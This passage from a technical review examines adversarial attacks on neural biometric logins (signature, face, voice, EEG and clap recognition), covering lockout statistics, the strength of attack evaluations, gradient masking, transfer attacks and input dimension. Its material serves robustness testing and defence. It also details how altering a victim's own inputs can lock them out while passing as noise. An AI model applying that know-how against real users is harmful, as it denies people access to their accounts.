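| Attempts by one user | Interval if none succeed | Interval if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–28% | 24–76% |
| 20 | 0–16% | 30–70% |
| 50 | 0–7% | 37–63% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 40–60% |

Ten refusals out of ten are therefore compatible with a true availability of more than a quarter. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, is useless here because every resample of ten refusals is also ten refusals. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, found that bootstrap intervals fail badly for the same reason when the FRR is near zero.

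The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Five photographs of one person make ten pairs, but a single blurred photograph affects four of them, so the ten comparisons give less information than ten separate visits would. Counting each visit once is the safest way to draw one user's curve.

For the system's average FRR, Fogliato and colleagues replace the number of comparisons in the Wilson formula with an effective sample size:

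n* = FRR(1 − FRR) / Var(FRR)

The variance comes from differences between people, and the effective sample size, n*, cannot be smaller than the number of people. Suppose a tester attacks 13 users 100 times each, and the system always refuses one of them and never the others. The average FRR is 7.7%. Because all the refusals come from one person, n* is only 13, and the interval is 1% to 33%, rather than the 6.4% to 9.3% given by treating the 1,300 attempts as independent. More attempts by the same 13 people would not narrow the interval, because another 13 people might include no one as vulnerable, or three who are.

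The worst user's measured availability can be low by chance alone. If 20 users each have a true availability of 90% and make ten attempts, there is a 77% chance that at least one of them will score 70% or lower. A tester can avoid this error by using half of the attempts to identify the worst user and the other half to measure that user's availability.

Recording the smallest ε at which the system refuses each attempt helps to estimate the halving strength. For example, ten attempts that the clean system accepts might have the values 0.08, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.26, 0.30, 0.33, 0.41 and 0.52. Availability halves at 0.22, when the system refuses the fifth attempt. The range from the second value to the ninth, 0.12 to 0.41, is a 98% confidence interval for the median, whatever the shape of the distribution. The interval is wide, but it separates this user from one whose availability halves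 at 0.02.

### From refusals to lockout

A refused user normally tries again. If the system allows k attempts and each fails independently with probability f, the chance that all fail is fᵏ.

| FRR per attempt | All 5 fail | All 10 fail | All 50 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

Retries make weak attacks almost harmless but do little against strong ones. With five attempts, the chance of lockout reaches 50% when the FRR is 87%. The signature study's FGSM curve reaches that FRR at about ε = 0.39, whereas a single attempt already has a 50% chance of failing at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.4, where the attacked user's FRR was 92%, all five attempts would fail 66% of the time.

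The columns for 5, 10 and 50 attempts match limits in NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the current *Digital Identity Guidelines*, finalized in July 2025. A biometric system may allow at most five consecutive failures, or ten if it has approved checks against masks, recordings and other fakes. After that, it must delay each further attempt by at least 30 seconds. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with those checks, it must turn off biometric authentication. An agency may set lower limits on failures.

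Under these rules, five failures slow the user down but don't lock them out. The system would disable the biometric only after another 45 failures, with at least 22 minutes of enforced waiting, for a user without the higher allowance. Most people would give up much earlier, so five failures may be a more realistic measure of lost access. NIST also requires a non-biometric alternative for every user. A successful attack therefore doesn't necessarily lock the victim out of the account, but it does force them to use the alternative, which may suit an attacker who has already stolen a PIN.

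Adversarial perturbations are useful to an attacker who can alter the victim's own attempts, for example through malware between the sensor and the network. An attacker who can submit attempts in the victim's name doesn't need them, since five samples from a stranger would use up the allowance. When the victim's own attempts are altered, the log records the right person at the right device, with what look like poor readings. Usoltsev and colleagues expect that an operator could attribute these refusals to noise or the ordinary shortcomings of biometrics, and so miss the attack for some time.

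### Why the attempts are not independent

NIST tolerates some false rejections partly because users can often overcome them by repeating the measurement. Repeating it works when the cause is temporary, such as a badly placed finger, but malware that alters every input will also alter the next attempt. The user's second signature also resembles the first, with the same pen, posture and mood, so it probably has a similar margin and fails at a similar ε. If the device resubmits an identical recording to the same network under the same deterministic attack, the result cannot change.

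Suppose a user's FRR averages 50%, but is 90% in half of all sessions and 10% in the other half. The chance that five attempts in one session all fail is

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 29.5%

which is more than nine times the 3% that independence would give. After four refusals, the fifth attempt has a 90% chance of failing, because the user is almost certainly in a bad session. In the extreme case, where the attack is active in half of the sessions and refuses everything, the chance of lockout is 50%. When the FRR varies between sessions in this way, the true figure lies between fᵏ and f. A user who reacts to a refusal by signing more carefully or moving to better light may do better than this, if the change adds enough margin.

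Using the system's average FRR in the formula leads to a far larger error. If the system always refuses one user in 13 and never refuses the rest, the average is 7.7%, and the formula gives a lockout probability of 0.077⁵, or about three in a million, even though one user in 13 is locked out every time. NIST's target of an FRR below 5% has the same weakness because it applies to the system as a whole. If all users were equally active, a system that always refused one in 25 and never refused the rest would meet the target with an FRR of 4%.

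A tester can measure lockout directly instead of assuming that attempts fail independently. The tester records several sessions per user with at least five attempts in each, attacks every attempt as the threat model allows, and counts the sessions in which the first five all fail. Each session counts as one observation in the confidence interval, so even 20 lockouts in 20 sessions are consistent with a true lockout rate as low as 84%.

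## Checking whether the attack was strong enough

A weak attack can make a network look robust because it misses damaging perturbations that a more thorough attacker would find. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists the usual causes of weak attacks: too few iterations, an unsuitable step size, a loss that doesn't match the attacker's goal, and too few types of attack.

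### Four checks

Iterative attacks should do at least as much damage as one-step attacks at the same ε, because they can correct their direction after each step. Durgule (2026) notes in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* that one-step FGSM underestimates the worst case for this reason. If FGSM does more damage than an iterative attack, the tester should suspect the iterative attack's step size or code, or a misleading gradient. Guo and colleagues' signature tests fail this check, because FGSM caused every genuine signature to be rejected, while 50-step PGD caused almost none to be.

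White-box attacks should also do at least as much damage as black-box ones, since an attacker who has the weights can run any black-box attack too. Zarras et al. divide black-box attacks into three kinds. Transfer-based attacks compute the perturbation on a substitute network, score-based attacks estimate gradients from the target's scores, and decision-based attacks use only the target's final decision. If any of them does more damage than the gradient attack under the same norm and ε, the gradient attack did not find the most damaging perturbations.

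The third check is to add steps until accuracy stops falling. Durgule attacked small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using 20 steps of 0.25ε, so the total movement could be five times ε. The attack started from a random point and had three restarts, and Durgule kept the worst result for each image. The loss levelled off before the last step, but in Bai and colleagues' voice tests the error rate was still climbing after 50 steps.

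A flat loss curve shows only that the search has converged. Durgule found similar average loss curves in networks whose accuracy under attack differed substantially. The number of steps before the decision flipped distinguished those networks better.

Finally, accuracy should fall to its minimum when ε is large enough. An attacker who can change every pixel by half the full range can turn any photograph into the same uniform grey, leaving the network no way to tell users apart. A working attack usually reduces accuracy to zero at a much smaller ε. If accuracy levels off above zero, the search is probably failing, unless the attack is a universal perturbation that has reached its maximum effect.

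An attack can pass all four checks and still miss perturbations, so passing is necessary but not sufficient.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when damaging perturbations exist but the gradient an attack computes is useless for finding them. A simple change to Ana's voice system can cause it. The system's raw scores were 4.0 for Ana, 2.5 for Boris and 1.0 for Carla. Suppose the developer multiplies every score by 100. The ranking stays the same, so the system makes the same decisions and is just as easy to fool.

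But Boris's probability is now about 10⁻⁶⁵, and the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for Boris and Carla and exactly 1 for Ana. Every entry of the cross-entropy gradient is then zero. FGSM takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the clean recording at any ε, so the tester sees perfect accuracy under attack.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients like these in two networks that were trained on voting data and often gave outputs of exactly 1 and 0. With a third network, the damage did not grow steadily with ε, which is another warning sign. Training meant to make a network robust can also cause masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established method of this kind, causes it at certain batch sizes and learning rates.

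A loss built from raw scores, such as the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids the rounding problem. The DLR divides the true user's lead over the strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For Ana this is 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.5, and it stays 0.5 when her scores are multiplied by 100. The attacker lowers this ratio, and the decision changes when it falls below zero. The ratio needs at least three outputs. *Busting the Paper Ballot* used a modified version to overcome the zero gradients.

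A verifier that compares embeddings has no softmax, so this failure cannot occur when the attacker uses the similarity score directly. Other losses cause the same problem where they are flat, as the usual contrastive loss is for forgeries beyond its margin.

### Combining several attacks

Because attacks fail for different reasons, testers often run several and count an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 60 of 100 inputs, and 40 of those inputs are the same. The network's accuracy is 40% against either attack alone, but 20% against both, because together they fool it on 80 inputs.

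The best-known combination is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss
- the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack
- Square Attack, the black-box random search from the signature study.

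The tester chooses only the norm and ε for AutoAttack. One of its four attacks, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients, so the tester can also compare white-box and black-box attacks. Croce and Hein found that some of the four failed dramatically on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well.

According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack lowered the measured accuracy of all but one of more than 50 defended models, often by more than 10 percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still applies it, at several values of ε, to 1,024 examples per model. But AutoAttack doesn't find every successful perturbation. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) used a program to choose which attacks to combine and how many steps each should run. For 29 of 45 leading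 defences, the combination gave a stricter result than the best previously known evaluation.

The code that implements an attack matters as much as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image networks under the same computing budget. It scored each attack by how closely its accuracy curve followed the lowest curve that all the attacks together could produce, with 100% meaning no measurable difference. Auto-PGD scored 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and 90.9% in another software library. The paper traces such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Its framework keeps the best perturbation found during the search, whereas many libraries return the last one and can lose an earlier success.

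AutoAttack's losses are designed for models with one output per user. For a verifier, a tester can build a similar set of attacks by running PGD on the similarity score, the boundary attack on the score minus the threshold, and Square Attack using only the score's value.

### Three studies under the checks

The table applies the checks to the signature study, the face study and DeepClap, a smartwatch login that recognises people by how they clap.

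| System | Iterative beats one-step | White-box beats black-box | More steps change nothing | Accuracy reaches its floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Not tested | No | Not tested | Yes, near ε = 0.5 |
| Faces | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | No, 34% left |
| DeepClap | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | No, 88% left |

The signature study, *Adversarial Attacks Impact on the Neural Network Performance and Visual Perception*, clearly fails the second check, because Square Attack ended the user's access at a far smaller ε than FGSM. One-step FGSM probably understated the white-box risk, although Usoltsev and colleagues conclude that the black-box attack is "much more effective". The lower of the two availability figures at each ε is therefore the better estimate of what a white-box attacker could do. On that estimate, the user's availability halves at an ε between 0.01 and 0.04,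 instead of at 0.25.

Gradients of exactly zero cannot be the main cause, because FGSM would then have left the signatures unchanged at every ε, yet it eventually locked the user out. More probably, the gradient at the clean signature poorly predicted how the model's output would change over such a long step. PGD with small steps would test this directly.

The two attacks may also have been run on different networks, because Square Attack needed a changed input layer and the researchers may have retrained the network after adding it. At ε = 0.01, system accuracy was five points lower under Square Attack than under FGSM, and the attacked user's extra refusals account for only about two of those points. Usoltsev and colleagues also used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but their poor score was for Auto-PGD, so it isn't evidence of a fault in the toolbox's FGSM.

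Mahmoudifar's face attack passes the only check the data allow, because PGD did more damage than FGSM at all five strengths. But its seven steps of ε/7 add up to exactly ε, so it could only just reach the edge of the perturbation budget. Durgule's settings allow five times that movement. A fairer test would repeat the attack at ε = 0.010 with 20, 50 and 100 steps of ε/4 and several random starts. Until then, 34% is an upper limit on the system's accuracy at that strength.

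The failure to reach the floor is less worrying here because the study stopped while accuracy was still falling, by more than 10 points between the last two strengths. The score model fitted to the same data predicts accuracy below 1% at an ε of about 0.023, which is below the common 8/255 budget. Extending the test to 0.03 or a little beyond would show whether accuracy falls that far.

### DeepClap's claim of resilience

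For *DeepClap*, Buriro and Mwaita (2023) recorded 20 people clapping softly while wearing a smartwatch. Their system turns the motion readings into 82 statistics, such as means and variances, and a five-layer network on a server uses these to decide which user clapped. The system was about 97% accurate on two-second claps. They then attacked it with FGSM at ten strengths from 0.001 to 0.010 and called it resilient because accuracy "did not decrease much".

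| ε | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.7% |
| 0.002 | 94.2% |
| 0.003 | 89.7% |
| 0.006 | 90.6% |
| 0.009 | 86.5% |
| 0.010 | 88.0% |

At ε = 0.010, the error rate had risen from 3% to 12%. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise, because the recordings would give about 1,000 test claps if the two-second samples do not overlap, and chance would then move the accuracy by only a point or so. Buriro and Mwaita themselves call a classifier susceptible if its accuracy is meaningfully higher on clean data than on FGSM data, and a nine-point gap seems to meet that test.

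The attack strengths are also very small. Buriro and Mwaita argue that this range suits tables of measurements better than the larger values used for images, but they do not say how they scaled the features. If they divided each feature by its standard deviation, the strongest attack moved it by a hundredth of a standard deviation. If they left the features in raw units, the size of the attack relative to each feature's spread would vary from one feature to the next.

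Accuracy rises between some neighbouring strengths, probably because FGSM always uses the full ε and can overshoot a perturbation that a smaller step would have found. Counting a clap as broken at every ε above the smallest one that breaks it would remove these rises and lower the curve. The experiment shows that one small gradient step lowers accuracy by about nine points, but it does not support the claim of resilience because it includes no iterative attack, black-box attack or larger ε.

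### From white-box results to weaker attackers

The success rate of a strong white-box attack sets an upper limit on a weaker attacker's success rate at the same ε, but it doesn't predict how well the weaker attacker will do. Benegui and Ionescu measured the gap between the two in an early study of identifying phone users from motion-sensor data.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Systems for User Identification*, Benegui and Ionescu (2020) used recordings of 50 people tapping a phone screen while seated. Each tap gave 1.5 seconds of accelerometer and gyroscope readings, about 150 values on each of six axes. They repeated the six signals in a set pattern to form a greyscale image, then trained four convolutional networks, a type designed for images, to identify the user. The networks had 4, 6, 9 and 12 layers. Each learned from 160 taps per user, which left 40 per user, or 2,000 in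 all, for the attacks.

They attacked each network with four methods and then gave the altered taps to the other three. They also combined all four networks in a vote weighted by each network's accuracy.

| Attack | Error on the attacked network | Error on the other networks | Error of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5–8.3% | – | 2.5% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 5.3–9.3% | 2.8–3.1% |
| FGSM | 99.5–100% | 11.6–25.2% | 8.5–15.8% |
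| Boundary Attack | 99.95–100% | 25.9–83.4% | 24.5–65.9% |
| Saliency map | 100% | 30.8–93.2% | 48.1–86.8% |

Every method made the network it targeted almost useless, but DeepFool's examples barely affected the other networks. The six-layer network even made fewer errors on DeepFool examples built for other networks than on clean taps.

DeepFool stops just past the attacked network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is usually somewhere else. In the three-value example, DeepFool cut the score from 0.50 to 0.296, just below the threshold of 0.30. A second verifier with weights of (0.5, −0.2, 0.2) and the same threshold would score that altered input at 0.352 and accept it. An FGSM perturbation of 0.30, computed on the first verifier, would lower the second one's score to 0.27, so both would reject the user.

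Perturbation size may therefore explain much of the ranking in the table. The Boundary Attack starts with a large perturbation and gradually shrinks it. Benegui and Ionescu stopped the attack after at most five iterations, which probably left the changes large. Their version of FGSM increased the perturbation until the network made a mistake. They did not hold the four methods to a common ε or report the sizes of the changes. The near-100% error rates show that the networks can be fooled, but not how small a change is enough to fool them. They also don't establish the researchers' interpretation that saliency maps transfer best at equal strength.

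Network depth also affected how well the examples transferred. Saliency-map examples built for the 4-layer network caused an error rate of 30.8% on the 12-layer one, while examples built for the 12-layer network caused an error rate of 93.2% on the 4-layer one. Benegui and Ionescu conclude that deeper networks resist transferred examples better and that examples built for them transfer better.

Two features of the experiment favour the attacker. The substitute networks were trained on the same taps from the same 50 users, data an outsider would rarely have. The attacks also changed the finished image, where each sensor reading appears several times. If they changed the copies of one reading by different amounts, no real movement of the phone could have produced the altered image.

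Face recognition shows a similar gap. In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024), attacks succeeded 79% to 100% of the time on the network used to build them, but only 0.2% to 32.5% on two other face networks. One of these attacks randomly resizes and pads the image at every step. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) explains that such changes keep an iterative attack from fitting too closely to one network. So the extra steps that make a white-box test more accurate can make its examples less useful against a different network.

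### A black-box test of brain-signal logins

A tester can also directly measure how often the weaker attacker succeeds. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, by Tapal and Bagley (2026), does this for EEG logins. The attacker has somebody's brain recording, submits altered versions under the victim's name, and sees only whether the system accepts them. The main attack uses eight kinds of alteration, such as adding noise or mixing channels, and gradually shifts towards those that work. It makes 1,000 attempts per recording day.

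Tapal and Bagley compared the results with how often the system accepts an impostor's unaltered recording. They set the threshold so that the system would refuse about 10% of genuine attempts.

| What the user does during recording | Impostors accepted, unaltered | Accepted under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Watches rapidly flashed images or letters | 10–11% | 14–16% |
| Rests | 81–90% | 76–86% |
| Imagines moving a hand | 0–7% | 0–5% |

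The middle column shows that the systems for resting users accept most impostors even without the attack. Without that column, the attack would look very effective against them, but it slightly reduced the acceptance rate because it had to alter every recording. Tapal and Bagley recommend against using resting EEG for authentication at all. The attack made a real difference only for flashed images and letters, where it raised the acceptance rate by three to five percentage points.

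Imagined movement resisted almost every attack. The exception used gradients from a substitute model and worked mainly against the few vulnerable users described earlier. Tapal and Bagley conclude that, within the scope of their tests, these systems need no change, and they name a white-box attack as the natural next step. That step matters because one attacker's failure in a black-box test does not show that other attacks would fail.

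The measured success rate depends heavily on the choice of attack. When a linear support vector machine, which learns a boundary between users, replaced the simple classifier, the main attack succeeded only about 1% of the time on the flashed-image and letter recordings, while two attacks that generate perturbations with neural networks reached 19% to 20%. None of the classifiers is itself a neural network, so these rates do not carry over to neural EEG systems. A real service that followed NIST's limits on consecutive failed attempts might also stop the attack's search early.

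## Input dimension and data representation as causes of vulnerability

An ε that barely affects one system can disable another, and part of the difference may come from the input. An attacker can change tens of thousands of values in a face photograph but only 144 in the signature system's input. More values make a system easier to attack if they help the attacker more than they help the network authenticate users.

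### Why many small changes add up

Take a linear score with n weights of equal size, scaled so that the list of weights has length one. Each weight then has a magnitude of 1/√n. FGSM moves every value by ε in the harmful direction, so the score moves by

n × ε × 1/√n = ε√n

| Input | n | Score moved by FGSM | Typical shift from random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature features | 144 | 12ε | ε |
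| Colour face, 160 by 160 pixels | 76,800 | 277ε | ε |

When the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel, so noise does no more damage to a large input than to a small one. An attack moves the score most when the weights are equal, whereas a score that depended on a single value would move by only ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the shift to grow in proportion to n because they held the average weight fixed. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that developers usually give a unit smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, which reduces the growth to √n. They prove √n growth for most standard feedforward networks at the start of training, almost regardless of architecture.

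The margin may also grow with n, so the face system is not necessarily 23 times easier to attack than the signature system. Suppose a developer enlarges an image by copying each pixel into a block of b by b identical pixels. To keep the weight vector at length one, each copy gets 1/b of the original pixel's weight. With b² copies of each pixel, the margin and the FGSM shift both become b times larger, so the attacker needs the same ε as before.

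Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised this objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* and tested it on handwritten 3s and 7s. They enlarged the images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had a 2.7% error rate. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took an L2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The root-mean-square change per pixel was therefore almost the same, at 0.164 and 0.155, although the larger images had about 51 times as many pixels.

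Extra input values help the attacker if they carry no information about the user but have nonzero weights. Suppose 100 values with weights of 0.1 give a genuine user a margin of 0.5. FGSM moves the score by 10ε, so the attacker needs an ε of 0.05. If the input also includes 300 background values that never vary, with leftover weights of 0.02, they shift every clean score equally. The threshold can offset this shift, so accuracy doesn't change. But FGSM now moves the score by 16ε, so the attacker needs an ε of only about 0.031.

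Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) proved for two-layer networks that a larger gap between these two numbers does not hurt accuracy on clean data, but makes an ordinarily trained network more vulnerable to changes in directions in which real data never varies.

Ordinary training can also fail to use copied pixels well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained networks at each size. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients grew with √n and the networks became easier to fool. Training on PGD examples weakened and eventually removed this effect, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. Copied pixels add no information, so the extra vulnerability must have come from the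 networks and their training.

### When adversarial examples are unavoidable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, asked whether any classifier, however well trained, could escape the problem. They scaled every input value to lie between 0 and 1, which makes each input a point in an n-dimensional cube. Suppose someone picks a random input from class c. With at least the following probability, the classifier either gets it wrong already or can be made to do so by an L2 change of ε or less:

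1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

- c is one class, such as Ana's recordings.
- U_c is the highest value of that class's probability density. It is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, and it rises as the class packs into a smaller region.
- f_c is the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to class c. It does not appear in the formula, but the result requires it to be at most one half.
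- n does not appear either. It matters because a larger input can spread the same ε over more values.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects the −2πε² in the published theorem's exponent to −πε² to match the proof.

For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. In a colour face image of 160 by 160 pixels, an L2 change of 1 is an RMS change of 0.0036 per value, which is less than one grey level. In a list of 144 features, the same L2 change is an RMS change of a twelfth of the full range per feature.

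The proof uses concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces by which nearly every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. For example, average pixel value divides all possible images into a bright half and a dark half. If the pixels are random and independent, an image's distance from the dividing surface has a standard deviation of 0.29 for any n, while the cube's diagonal has length √n, or 277 for the face image. Only about 0.03% of images are in the bright half and farther than 1 from the dark half.

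Inputs the classifier does not assign to class c fill at least half the cube, so almost every point is close to one of them. The safe points, which are not close to any such input, occupy a tiny volume, so a class with a low maximum density cannot have much of its probability there.

Real classes are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. If a class fills only half the range in each dimension, its volume is 2⁻ⁿ and U_c is at least 2ⁿ. In that case, the formula guarantees a probability above zero only when the RMS change reaches about 0.47, nearly half the full range of every pixel.

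Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging images of digits by copying pixels leaves the best possible classifier exactly as vulnerable per pixel as before. They also compared digit images of 56 by 56 pixels with small colour photographs of objects. The two kinds of input have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072), but the photographs were far easier to attack, even after adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples. They concluded that the complexity of the images affects vulnerability more than their dimension does.

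Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a classifier can resist changes of size ε only if at least one class keeps nearly all its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the input dimension n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such classes localised. Localisation is not sufficient, since two users' data could occupy the same small region, but a robust classifier exists if the regions are also far enough apart. The proof does not provide a general way to train one. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), which tried to estimate concentration of measure from real datasets, also concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

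For verification, the bound is more relevant to lockout than to impersonation. A verifier that accepts less than half of all possible inputs meets the condition on f_c for its genuine user. The theorem does not cover impostors, because such a verifier refuses more than half the cube.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of resolution directly. They started from large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side, so that the subject stayed the same while n grew. They used three datasets:

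- VegSeed: 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed
- Food-30: 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes
- ResynthDB: 17,411 synthetic images, which the network had to attribute to one of 10 image generators.

They used four architectures: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet50 and a classifier built on CLIP, a pretrained image encoder. They tested each with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression and with a denoiser. In total, they trained 192 networks, each on images of only one resolution.

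The attack was PGD with small steps and an L2 limit too large to restrict the perturbation. It ran for at most 5,000 steps and stopped as soon as the network's decision changed. The researchers then recorded the mean squared error (MSE) between the clean and altered images. Their main measure is the MSE needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

| Dataset and network | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | Factor |
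|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, most robust network at each size | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15 |
| VegSeed, ResNet50 with adversarial training | 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 |
| Food-30, ResNet50 with adversarial training | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 |
| Food-30, ResNet50 without defence | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.8 |
| ResynthDB, most robust network at each size | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23 |
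| ResynthDB, ResNet50 with adversarial training | 5.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 235 |

The fall from 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ is for VegSeed and corresponds to a drop in the RMS change from 6.6 grey levels to 1.7. However, the two values come from different architectures, because EfficientNet was the most robust at 64 pixels and ResNet50 was the most robust at 400. ResNet50 alone shows a smaller fall.

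These are changes per pixel. The total L2 change for the most robust VegSeed networks rose from 2.9 to 4.6, so reporting only L2 size could have led to the opposite conclusion.

Increasing the image's side length from 64 to 400 pixels raises the input dimension n 39-fold. Under the linear model, the necessary MSE would stay constant if the margin grew with √n and fall 39-fold if the margin did not grow. The ResNet50 results for seeds and food lie between these two cases. The 235-fold fall on ResynthDB exceeds both, which suggests that the margin shrank. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues think dimension may matter more when a classifier relies on weak cues, as it must to distinguish image generators.

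Adversarial training complicates the comparison between input sizes. It used up to 200 steps of 0.01. If those are L2 lengths, as is usual, the training perturbations had an RMS size of at most 0.018 at 64 pixels but only 0.003 at 400, so the networks with larger inputs were trained on much fainter attacks. This cannot fully explain their greater vulnerability, because undefended networks on Food-30 also became easier to fool as input size increased.

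CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, but without a defence its necessary MSE on Food-30 still fell 6.5-fold. The encoder's input size didn't change, so the cause must be the extra detail in the pictures or the attacker's greater freedom to alter them before resizing.

Larger inputs also narrowed the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks on VegSeed, where forcing a chosen label took 3.8 times the MSE of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.25 times at 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio rose slightly, from 3.5 to 3.9. The researchers proved that the extra distortion needed to force a chosen label vanishes as n grows, if the classes are spread out and each keeps at least a fixed share of the input space. A verifier that accepts only a tiny share of possible inputs does not meet the second condition.

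They also measured how localised the classes are. For each class, they computed the volume of a box containing all its images, then divided the negative logarithm of that volume by n. For VegSeed, the average rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96. They had to add rotated, cropped and filtered copies to bring each class to at least 30,000 images, barely more than the 27,648 values in each of the largest images. This may exaggerate the rise. But the averages would have to be hundreds of times smaller for Shafahi and colleagues' bound to guarantee anything at the distortions in the table.

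Spread-out classes therefore can't explain the results. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data or the design of neural networks.

Higher resolution also improved clean accuracy, so under a very weak attack, networks could still make fewer errors overall on the larger images. This may reconcile the study with another experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in which PGD-trained networks balanced accuracy and vulnerability better on photographs of 256 by 256 pixels than on shrunken copies. The attack in that experiment changed each pixel by at most a fifth of a grey level.

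### An earlier test of size and contrast

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, had already varied image size on five standard datasets. They used FGSM, iterative FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks, with L∞ limits from 2/255 to 16/255.

Undefended networks were most robust on the smallest images of digits and clothing (14 by 14 pixels), with one exception. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, they did better at the original 32 by 32 pixels than at 16 by 16 or 64 by 64. Pan and Zufelt call this a "sweet spot", where images are detailed enough to learn from but give the attacker little extra room. They drew no conclusion for undefended networks on ImageNet, which contains larger photographs, because the attacks cut accuracy to 3.1% or less at every size.

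Applying JPEG compression or a smoothing method first changed the ranking of image sizes. Accuracy on larger images was often higher under weak attacks but fell faster as ε grew. On the smallest digits, smoothing reduced accuracy more than most of the attacks did.

Pan and Zufelt also retrained the networks on images at half, normal and double contrast. Higher contrast usually made them more robust. On digits, clean accuracy was about 98% at all three settings, but the half-contrast network trailed by 7 to 8 points at ε = 2/255, and by 33 points under FGSM at 16/255. Much of this is probably because halving the contrast halves the difference between any two images while ε stays the same, which is roughly equivalent to doubling ε. If the attacker alters the image before the system raises its contrast, the perturbation grows too, and the advantage should largely disappear.

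### What this means for authentication data

The experiments above used ordinary pictures, such as digits, clothing, food and seeds. None tested whether a face, voice or signature system becomes easier to attack when it is retrained on larger inputs. *Similarity-based Gray-box Adversarial Attack Against Deep Face Recognition* (2022) comes closer. In one of its tests, the attacker edited source photographs of several sizes to match a target photograph of 160 by 160 pixels. A source of 250 by 250 pixels had the highest success rate, while one of 500 by 500 took the least time. However, this test varied the size of the photograph the attacker edits, not the resolution at which the network learns.

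A full Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves L2 distances. An attacker whose perturbation of the signal is limited in L2 norm therefore has the same options whether the network receives the raw signal or its transform, so any difference in robustness must come from what the network learns.

An L∞ limit on the readings does not carry over as directly to the frequency features. A smooth wave of amplitude ε across 1,000 pen readings has an L2 size of about 22ε, and all of it can fall in one frequency. The signature system keeps only the lowest frequencies, which removes fast perturbations, but an attacker who knows the system would use slow ones. The √n rule is not a reliable basis for expecting a large gain in robustness from replacing thousands of readings with 144 features, because it compares an ε per reading with an ε per feature. Usoltsev and colleagues did not attack a network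 that used the raw signal, so their study cannot show whether the raw signal or the features are safer.

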